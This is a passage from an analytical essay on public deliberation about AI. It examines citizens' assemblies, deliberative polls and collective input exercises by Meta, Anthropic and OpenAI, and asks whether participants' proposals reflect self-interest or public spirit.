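This is still far below 59%, but the limit of two choices probably accounts for much of the difference. Nearly as many respondents were worried about job losses as about privacy (59% and 65%), yet four times as many made privacy a priority. Someone whose third concern is unemployment could say they were worried about it in one question but would have no choice left for it in the other. Respondents may also see unemployment as an issue for labour policy rather than AI policy.

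### How work became one of five issues

The 40 members met for four days over two weekends. They heard from experts and two members of the Swiss parliament, discussed the subject in small groups and identified eight clusters of issues. On the third day they reduced these to five, merging some and setting one aside. One of the five was preparing the world of work for AI, including "social and financial protection".

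The members' proposals on work included a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, changes to unemployment insurance, and retraining funded partly by professional unions and other umbrella organisations. Deliberation may have turned work from a minor priority in the survey into a major one in the final report. The members had heard evidence and listened to one another, and their request for support for "people who may lose their job" sounds like concern for others.

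But the issue of work could have reached the final five without anyone changing their mind. Protecting workers ranked fourth of the six priorities in the survey, so it would have been included if the members had picked the survey's top five. If the members were like the other respondents, about seven of the 40 (17%) had already made it a priority, enough to raise the subject in small groups. The assembly's format gave each issue about the same number of proposals, so the space that work takes up in the report does not show how important members thought it was.

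The survey and the assembly also involved different groups of people. All 40 members had answered the survey, so the organisers could have compared each member's priorities before and at the end of the assembly. The 137 volunteers who did not join would have made a good control group, but the final report includes neither comparison.

It does describe an exit questionnaire, in which 39 members reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before. Greater fear of AI therefore seems unlikely to explain their interest in protecting workers. But as in the British experiment with ChatGPT, this does not show that people were thinking of others. The Swiss questionnaire results in the final report do not separate what members expected for themselves from what they expected for society.

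Another reason the proposals are weak evidence of public spirit is that members would pay little of the cost directly. A levy on AI providers appeals to people worried about their own jobs or their neighbours', and to people who just dislike technology companies. A proposal to tax members' own wages would have been stronger evidence of public spirit.

One exercise may also have encouraged members to think of others. On the second day they did a "power walk", which the organisers used to stress moral equality and to point out that some members might get more time to speak than others. This is a reasonable way to run a fair discussion, but any change in members' motives could have come from the exercise rather than from exchanging arguments.

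### Who joined the Swiss assembly

Of the people who received a letter, 10.5% answered the survey, and 24% of the respondents volunteered for the assembly. The 177 volunteers therefore made up about 2.5% of the people invited. The organisers drew the members from the volunteers by a weighted lottery designed to make the assembly resemble the population.

| | Survey respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Members (40) |
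|---|---|---|---|
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Right-leaning (8–10 on a scale to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Living in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

Volunteers were more educated, less right-leaning and more likely to live in Vaud, where the assembly met, than the other respondents. The lottery corrected some of this imbalance, but it could only balance the characteristics that the organisers included, which were age, sex, education, canton and politics. The organisers did not include income or job security.

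Most members had jobs, very few were unemployed, and most households had enough money or a surplus. People with jobs could lose them to AI, but money in reserve makes that less frightening. This makes it somewhat more plausible that members who wanted to protect workers were thinking of other people. The assembly also heard little from people for whom losing a job would be a disaster. Mansbridge and colleagues' argument implies that it most needed to hear the self-interest of those people.

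Members also voted regularly in Switzerland's frequent referendums. People who vote that often and give up two weekends to discuss AI policy may already care more than average about the public interest before they arrive. In the earlier formula, they would start with a low *w*, the weight a person gives to her own fate. An observer who found them public-spirited at the end could easily credit the discussion with a trait that had made them more likely to accept the invitation.

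### Meta's forum on chatbots

In October 2023, Meta worked with Stanford University and the Behavioural Insights Team to hold a much larger deliberative poll online over a weekend, with people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,545 participants and a control group of 1,108 people who answered the same surveys without taking part in the discussions.

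The main question was "what principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users?" Participants discussed 38 proposals in small video groups and questioned experts. Democracy Technologies reports that one of the two sessions addressed the question, "What principles should guide how AI chatbots offer guidance and advice?" Both questions are about principles that would apply to every user. A participant could answer by imagining what she would like from a chatbot or what would be safe for a lonely teenager.

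The table shows how participants' views and experience of AI changed.

| Country | AI has a positive impact: before | After | Had used a chatbot: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | 62.0% | 74.3% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | 61.7% | 69.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | 64.2% | 73.6% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | 59.5% | 71.3% |

All these increases were statistically significant. Some participants tried a chatbot for the first time between the two surveys, but that can explain little of the rise in optimism. In the British experiment, using ChatGPT made people at most 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as good. If it had the same effect on the 11.8% of Americans who were new users, it would have raised the American average by about 0.9 points, compared with an actual rise of 4.6.

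The statement "AI has a positive impact" does not specify who is affected. Other statements were about companies saving time, students losing the ability to think critically, or people feeling less lonely. In Germany, agreement that people would feel less lonely with chatbots rose from 31.3% to 38.9%. Someone who came to agree with this may still not want to confide in a chatbot themselves.

The most useful result for detecting a change of motive comes from comparing chatbot users with non-users. People who had never used a chatbot were generally more cautious, and much less willing to let chatbots be offensive. Chang and colleagues found that the two groups generally moved towards each other during the weekend. Users have a greater personal stake in how chatbots behave, so this convergence resembles the invented example in which job security stopped predicting support for the retraining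 tax.

It may have a different cause, since some non-users had become users by the second survey, and people in small groups may move toward each other's views out of politeness. It is also unclear which group was being selfish at the start. A user who wants a blunter chatbot may be thinking of her own enjoyment, and a non-user who opposes one may be protecting other people or just giving up something she never wanted.

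The control group is an advantage over the Swiss design because its members had also said they were interested in the forum. YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from its opt-in panels, and about a third expressed interest. But only 39% of those invited to the forum took part, compared with 74% of the control group, who only had to fill in another survey. The participants were therefore probably keener on the subject than the controls, and comparing the two groups does not completely remove the effect of self-selection.

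### Lived experience in Britain and Canada

Some organisers want members to draw on their own lives. The People's Panel on AI met in England in November 2023, during the British government's AI Safety Summit. *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023), published by HVM, the firm that ran the discussions, describes a plan for 12 randomly selected people to give "their verdict on AI" and recommend action. Over a week the members heard from experts, attended public events and discussed their own experience.

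Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, lists seven recommendations, including a "safe transition" into a world of work alongside AI, with training that employers might help to fund. As in Switzerland, the members proposed outside funding. They also said they had wanted to hear more at the summit about AI's current harms, the climate, the power of technologists, and ways to stop AI from becoming a weapon of mass destruction. These are mostly harms to society, which is unsurprising because the members were asked to judge AI as a whole.

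The panel defended its role by pointing out that "we citizens can do jury service". The comparison better supports the claim that ordinary people can weigh evidence than the claim that they are impartial, because courts normally exclude jurors who have a personal interest in the case, and nobody can be sure of having no interest in AI. Measuring how far the panel's members set their own interests aside would also have been difficult with so few people. The bulletin thanks 11 members by name, and in a group of that size, one person changing her mind shifts a percentage by about nine points.

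Canada's youth assembly, Gen(Z)AI, treated personal experience as a form of expertise. It brought together 100 people aged 17 to 23 at forums in four cities between November 2025 and March 2026. Small groups began with individual perspectives, then mapped shared values and problems, and then wrote recommendations (Hayes, Linley-Mota and colleagues, 2026, *Gen(Z)AI*). The assembly kept only the problem statements and recommendations that had at least 90% support.

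Members described harms they had experienced. Some in Toronto had come to rely on chatbots and found this hard to reverse, and several in Vancouver had "given up on data privacy" as early as age 14. The problems they agreed on were more general, such as emotional dependence among users, political polarisation and opaque data collection that might especially affect children and the elderly. One warning was that chatbots were "jeopardising our abilities to learn, work, and engage in civic discourse", where "our" could mean the people in the room, their generation or everyone.

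Hayes and colleagues write that members "were rarely only speaking for themselves", because they also worried about younger siblings, friends and future generations. The foreword describes them as speaking "in their own name". Both can be true, and Mansbridge and colleagues would see nothing wrong with members speaking for both themselves and others. But the first statement is the organisers' interpretation of the discussions, without a count of how often members talked about themselves or others.

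The procedure also favoured shared problems. Under the 90% rule, three objectors in a forum of about 25 people could block a statement, so a harm that only a few members had experienced would be included only if the others cared about it or could imagine it happening to them. The general wording may therefore reflect the rule as much as a change in members' motives.

The members' age matters most for the recommendations on age checks. SFU News' *Canadian youth lobby Ottawa for action on AI safety and online harms* (2026) reports that the proposals delivered to ministers and parliamentarians included an age-verification system to restrict access to generative AI. Most members were already adults, so they would probably keep their access while younger people lost it. They would still bear some of the burden, since they might have to prove their age, and they had warned in their own list of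 problems that age checks could expose users' data. They may have supported the checks out of concern for children, or because the heaviest restriction would fall on someone else. A survey of 14-year-olds might help show how much the second reason matters.

### Members as users and as citizens

Three more deliberative polls took place or had results published in 2025 and 2026. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025 on proposals in a Colorado law about software that makes decisions in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Comparing participants' final answers with the control group's could reliably detect only differences of more than about 9 percentage points nationally and about 18 in Colorado.

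The following month, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that can act on a user's behalf. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the guiding questions as "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" Participants supported agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants in the discussions were open to riskier uses with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it.

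That safeguard mainly protects the user. It would do little for a worker whose job the agent takes over, or for a patient who waits longer because other people's agents have booked all the appointments. Participants might have raised such harms if the organisers had asked how agents would affect the country. Six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal, took part in the forum, and they have an obvious reason to ask what their customers want.

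The table compares what organisers asked members to consider and the evidence they published about changes in members' views.

| Process | Guiding question or task | Whose interests it suggests | Evidence of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | "what role do we want it to play?" | Society's | More favourable view of AI in the exit survey |
| Meta forum on chatbots, 2023 | "what principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users?" | All users' | Before-and-after percentages by country |
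| People's Panel, 2023 | Give "their verdict on AI" and recommend action | Society's | None in the closing bulletin |
| Canadian youth assembly, 2025–26 | "How can we ensure that the next generation helps shape the future of AI?" | A generation's | Organisers' account of the discussions |
| US deliberation on AI policies, 2025 | Judge proposals in Colorado's law | The public's, including as workers and consumers | None in the online summary |
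| Forum on AI agents, 2025 | "How should AI agents be used?" | Users' | None in Meta's summary |

The Swiss question comes from the introduction to the EPFL AI Center's report, *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, and the Canadian one from Gen(Z)AI's online platform, *How can we ensure that the next generation helps shape the future*. None of the guiding questions asks members how AI will affect their own lives, and none of the evidence in the table separates these personal effects from AI's effect on society. Members who speak about the public good may therefore be answering the question they were given, whatever they privately care about.

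The third poll was about a product that would make the distinction fairly easy to test. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables* describes how 300 Americans and 250 Indians discussed user controls and society's expectations for wearable AI devices. Glasses that record video help the wearer remember things but take some privacy from the people around her. Organisers could ask each participant, before and after the discussion, which recording rules she would want as the wearer, as a stranger on the same bus, and for the country as a whole. If deliberation made people more public-spirited, wearers should become more willing to accept limits on their own glasses. People who never intend to buy a pair could support the same limits without giving anything up, so the organisers would have to report their answers separately.

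## Online exercises in which the public writes rules for AI models

Participants in a deliberative poll judge proposals that the organisers have written, but in a collective input exercise they can write the proposals themselves. In 2023 Anthropic went further and trained a language model on rules that members of the public had proposed and voted on. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to influence technology.

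### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

A *constitution* here is a list of principles for a model to follow. In Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, a model compares two replies to a message, picks the one that better fits a principle, and learns to give more replies like it. Anthropic had already written 58 principles for its Claude models. The experiment tested what would happen if the public wrote them instead.

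The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population on age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, to avoid junk answers. They assumed this would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But having heard of a product is a much weaker criterion than having talked about it in the past month. People who had paid no attention to AI could not vote, although it may affect them too.

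Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, and participants had to cast up to 30 votes before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The published average of 34 votes per person is really the number of votes per submitted statement.)

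Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because a language model has no means of doing so. That reason is sensible, but votes on the statement could have shown how participants weighed protecting other people against the user's interests.

Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement by how much both groups agreed with it. They selected statements from the highest score down until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. After merging similar statements and rewording them as instructions, they had 75 principles. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

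Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and an otherwise identical model on the company's own. The two did about equally well on language and math tests, and the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a stereotype test. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution.

On political questions, the public's model matched Americans' opinions less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the public's many principles about impartiality. People can want an impartial chatbot while holding strong opinions themselves, so the rules they write for it are a poor guide to their views on other subjects.

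### How Polis scores agreement

For each group, Polis estimates the share of voters who agree with a statement. It then multiplies the shares together. With two groups,

score = *g*₁ × *g*₂

where *g*₁ is the share who agree in the first group and *g*₂ the share in the second. Other platforms do this differently. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, explain that a similar platform, Remesh, uses the lowest share in any group as the score. Huang and colleagues used the product.

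The table gives invented results for a group of 800 people and a group of 200.

| Agree in group of 800 | Agree in group of 200 | Agree overall | Product (Polis) | Lowest share (Remesh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 68% | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 60% | 88% | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 85% | 85% | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 |

Two-thirds of all participants support the first statement, but its score is less than a quarter of the last statement's. The third statement is the most popular overall but scores lower than the last because the smaller group is lukewarm about it. Group size does not affect either score.

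The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* defends multiplying the groups' rates of agreement as protection against a "tyranny of the majority", because even one small group can block a statement by uniting against it. Without that protection, a majority could vote for a chatbot that suits them and insults everyone else. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that combining many people's preferences into a single training signal risks erasing the views of minorities.

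But the rule protects only minorities that the software detects. Polis forms its groups from votes on the statements, so people whose jobs AI threatens get no protection as a group if they vote like other participants on every other topic. The Computational Democracy Project warns that scores can vary significantly with the choice of groups. Blair and colleagues object to relying on a single division of the participants. They would split people into supporters and opponents of each statement in turn, score every other statement across that split, and average the results.

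They also found that the product can be higher when support is uneven. Suppose 60 people out of 100 agree with a statement, and the two groups have 70 and 30 members. If 60% of each group agrees, the product is 0.36. If everyone in the smaller group agrees but only 30 of the 70 in the larger group do, the product rises to 0.43. Remesh's rule would rank the even split higher.

In the 2023 experiment, the lowest score among the statements included in the constitution was 0.723, which a statement gets if about 85% of each group agrees. The median score was 0.70, so more than half of the 275 statements scored too low. Agreement was measured as a share of all votes, including passes, so someone who was unsure and passed lowered a statement's score as much as someone who opposed it.

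### The statements that failed

Two of the failed statements were about whether the AI should favor collective or individual interests. One was that it should put "the interests of the collective or common good over individual preferences or rights", and the other was that it should "prioritize personal responsibility and individual liberty over collective welfare". Huang and colleagues list both among the conflicting statements they left out because the groups did not agree on them.

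Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* includes one principle favouring the reply that "most encourages the common good between humans" and another favouring the one that "most respects human autonomy", but no rule for which should come first. Participants could agree to both because neither required them to give anything up. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

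The exclusion is weak evidence of what people wanted, because a score below 0.723 means only that fewer than 85% agreed in at least one group. One group may have favoured the common good and the other liberty, as in the first row of the table. Or most people in both groups may have rejected both statements because they thought the answer depends on the case, as in the second row, which has the same score. The description of the statements as conflicting suggests the first explanation. The researchers published the anonymised votes, so anyone can check which explanation is correct.

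Even the votes would be an imperfect measure of selfishness. A participant who puts liberty first may be thinking of other people's liberty, and one who is willing to pay more tax to help others may still refuse to let a machine override anyone's rights. The researchers wrote both statements themselves, as two of their 21 examples, so the statements don't show that the public raised the question.

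Those examples allow a rough test of what the scoring favours. The researchers had marked eight of the 21 as potentially controversial, including these two and others on free speech, marginalised communities and historical injustice. None of the eight has a direct equivalent among the 75 principles, while at least nine of the other 13 do. The closest match is a principle that discourages expanding on conspiracy theories. The 75 principles include instructions to choose the reply that is "most worthwhile", "most acceptable" or "as smart as possible", which hardly anyone would oppose.

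Huang and colleagues take the broad agreement as a sign that public participation might overcome partisan divisions, but they also note that people can agree on a general principle and disagree about how to apply it. A selection method that favors agreement will usually drop statements that rank one thing above another, which are the ones that would show how people weigh themselves against others.

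### What a vote on "the AI should" measures

People voting on how a chatbot should behave may be thinking of themselves or of other people, as in Meta's forum on chatbots. Under the public's principle on privacy, the chatbot should choose the reply that "least invades privacy". The principle does not specify whose privacy, while Anthropic's own version specifies information "belonging to others". Another of the public's principles covers harm "to the user or anyone else", so people worried about either could support it.

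The difference shows when the model has to apply a rule. One principle asks for the reply that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's principles refused, while the other model wrote one. People who agreed that AI should not be scary may have been thinking of a frightening technology or of children, and probably not of an adult who wants a ghost story.

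The format also leaves out most of the harms that people mention in polls. A constitution can guide a model's choice between two replies, but no such choice would prevent mass unemployment. The lack of a principle about jobs is therefore not evidence that participants were unconcerned about them.

An earlier exercise was more explicit about whom AI might harm. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI asked 1,000 Americans to propose and rank endings to a sentence that began "When it comes to making AI safe for the public". The wording directs attention to society, although participants could still name dangers they feared for themselves. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes the group as demographically representative. According to Andresen (2023), in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, the exercise aimed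 to produce a list of risks to guide how companies test their models.

### OpenAI's two rankings

OpenAI later asked people to judge examples instead of general rules. For its *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 messages to a chatbot, mostly on subjects where values differ. For each message, they ranked four possible replies. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. Participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

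This exercise came closer than the others to separating personal from collective judgments. Participants ranked the replies once by personal preference and once by what they thought would be best for the world overall (*Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, 2026). OpenAI's released data contain 18,384 rankings of each kind.

One of the messages asked whether people should stop eating beef. Of the 14 people who ranked the replies, eight gave the same order personally and for the world, and six changed it, mostly in small ways. One participant ranked a reply that defended beef as cultural heritage first personally and last for the world. Fourteen people are far too few for a general estimate, but the example shows that the method can detect differences between personal rankings and rankings for the world.

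Even so, the personal rankings have been used more. OpenAI compared its Model Spec with what participants preferred for themselves, and *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* also uses the personal rankings. Comparing the two rankings in all 18,384 pairs would show the subjects on which people want one thing from a chatbot but think the world needs another. It would probably understate the difference, because participants always gave their personal ranking first and could simply repeat it.

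OpenAI acknowledges that it designed the study to reveal individual preferences on particular messages, "without necessarily considering broader social factors" such as targeted political persuasion on a large scale. A ranking of what is best for the world only partly solves this, because a persuasive political message may seem harmless when one person asks for it and become dangerous only when a model writes millions of them. OpenAI made most of the judgments about society, while participants mainly supplied preferences. Its staff considered such dangers in an internal review, after which the company adopted some of the proposed changes and rejected or postponed others.

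The sample was also limited. Participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. OpenAI had chosen the messages in advance.

### Leaving out criteria that conflict

Participants in the OpenAI study also rated criteria for a good reply, from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could write their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turns these into two sets. The full set has about 15 criteria for each message, some of which contradict each other. The core set keeps up to four compatible criteria with high average ratings.

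The core set loses disagreement in a different way from Polis. Suppose nine in ten people rate a criterion +8 and the rest rate it −10. Its average is 6.2, so it could easily make the core set despite strong objections from a tenth of the participants. If those objectors formed their own group on Polis, they could reduce the criterion's score almost to zero. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the core set often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

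The loss may not matter much for some purposes. When Hitzig and colleagues used each set to compare pairs of replies, both sets led to the same choice about 90% of the time. But someone who wants to know what people disagreed about needs the full set, which OpenAI also published.

### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project has since moved from collecting rules for one model to regularly surveying people about life with AI. Its report *How the World Lives with AI* covers seven rounds of its Global Dialogues in 2025, with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Participants answered questions online and were also asked for their reasons.

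Several of the questions were about people's surroundings. Of the respondents, 53% thought AI would improve "community well-being" and 23% thought it would make it worse. For the availability of good jobs, 28% expected an improvement and 55% a decline. Neither question is purely personal or societal, because a person's community includes her, and a shortage of good jobs could affect her, her children or only strangers.

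When asked about relationships with AI, 17% of participants found it acceptable to have an AI as a romantic partner, and 11% would consider it themselves. Two-thirds used AI for emotional support at least once a month, while 87% feared that children would become emotionally dependent on it. The project concludes that adults accept for themselves what they consider dangerous for children. These views may be consistent, because children may be more vulnerable. They could also be another case of people thinking that others are easier to influence.

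The report also claims that the more people use AI, the more they fear its effect on the economy. It supports this with overall figures, such as the 55% who were pessimistic about good jobs and the 75% of employees whose employers expected them to use AI at least weekly, but does not compare heavy users with light ones. The Annenberg survey did compare them, and heavy users were less pessimistic about AI's effect on the country.

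A typical round of the project has about 1,000 participants from around 70 countries, or roughly 14 per country. That is too few to describe opinion in most of those countries, though the project calls its sample globally representative. The high share of participants who turn to AI for emotional support also suggests that the sample includes few people who rarely go online or have never used a chatbot.

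In an eighth round, 1,041 people in 64 countries answered questions about the economic future they wanted from AI, including ways to share the wealth it creates. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* mentions proposals such as an AI dividend for workers who lose their jobs. People who favour such a payment might also receive it, so their support could come from concern for their own finances or for society as a whole.

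### Interviews with users

AI companies can now interview far more people than a polling firm could, because a model conducts the interviews. Anthropic first tried this with 1,250 professionals, asking how they used AI and what role they imagined for it in their future. These questions were mainly personal, and people without jobs could not answer them as workers.

Anthropic then invited everyone with an account for its chatbot Claude to an interview about their hopes and fears. Its *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within a week, in 70 languages. According to Sim's *81,000 People Share their Views on AI*, the fears covered AI's impact "on them and the world". Like California's consultation, the interviews invited people to discuss both kinds of impact but did not ensure that they kept them separate. An interviewer can at least follow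 up, and a model could ask every worried person whom they were worried about.

The large number of interviews does not make up for the people who were missing. A random sample of 80,508 people would have a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point. But the invitation went only to people with Claude accounts, which left out those who avoid AI because they think it harms society, and only people willing to talk to an AI about AI accepted it. In Annenberg's summer survey, heavy users were 10 percentage points less likely than adults in general to expect AI to harm the United States. If Claude's users differ from the public as much as those heavy users did, the resulting error would be about 30 times the margin of error.

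Anthropic has also surveyed people who may not use its products. In the first round of its Public Record, described in *Hard questions*, 52,000 Americans gave their biggest hopes and concerns about AI. Asking people for their "biggest" concern leaves them to decide whether to answer for themselves or for the country. Anthropic found that answers to most questions differed little by party, geography or education. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Yet in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises on model behaviour, the company or its research partners decided which of the public's preferences would count.
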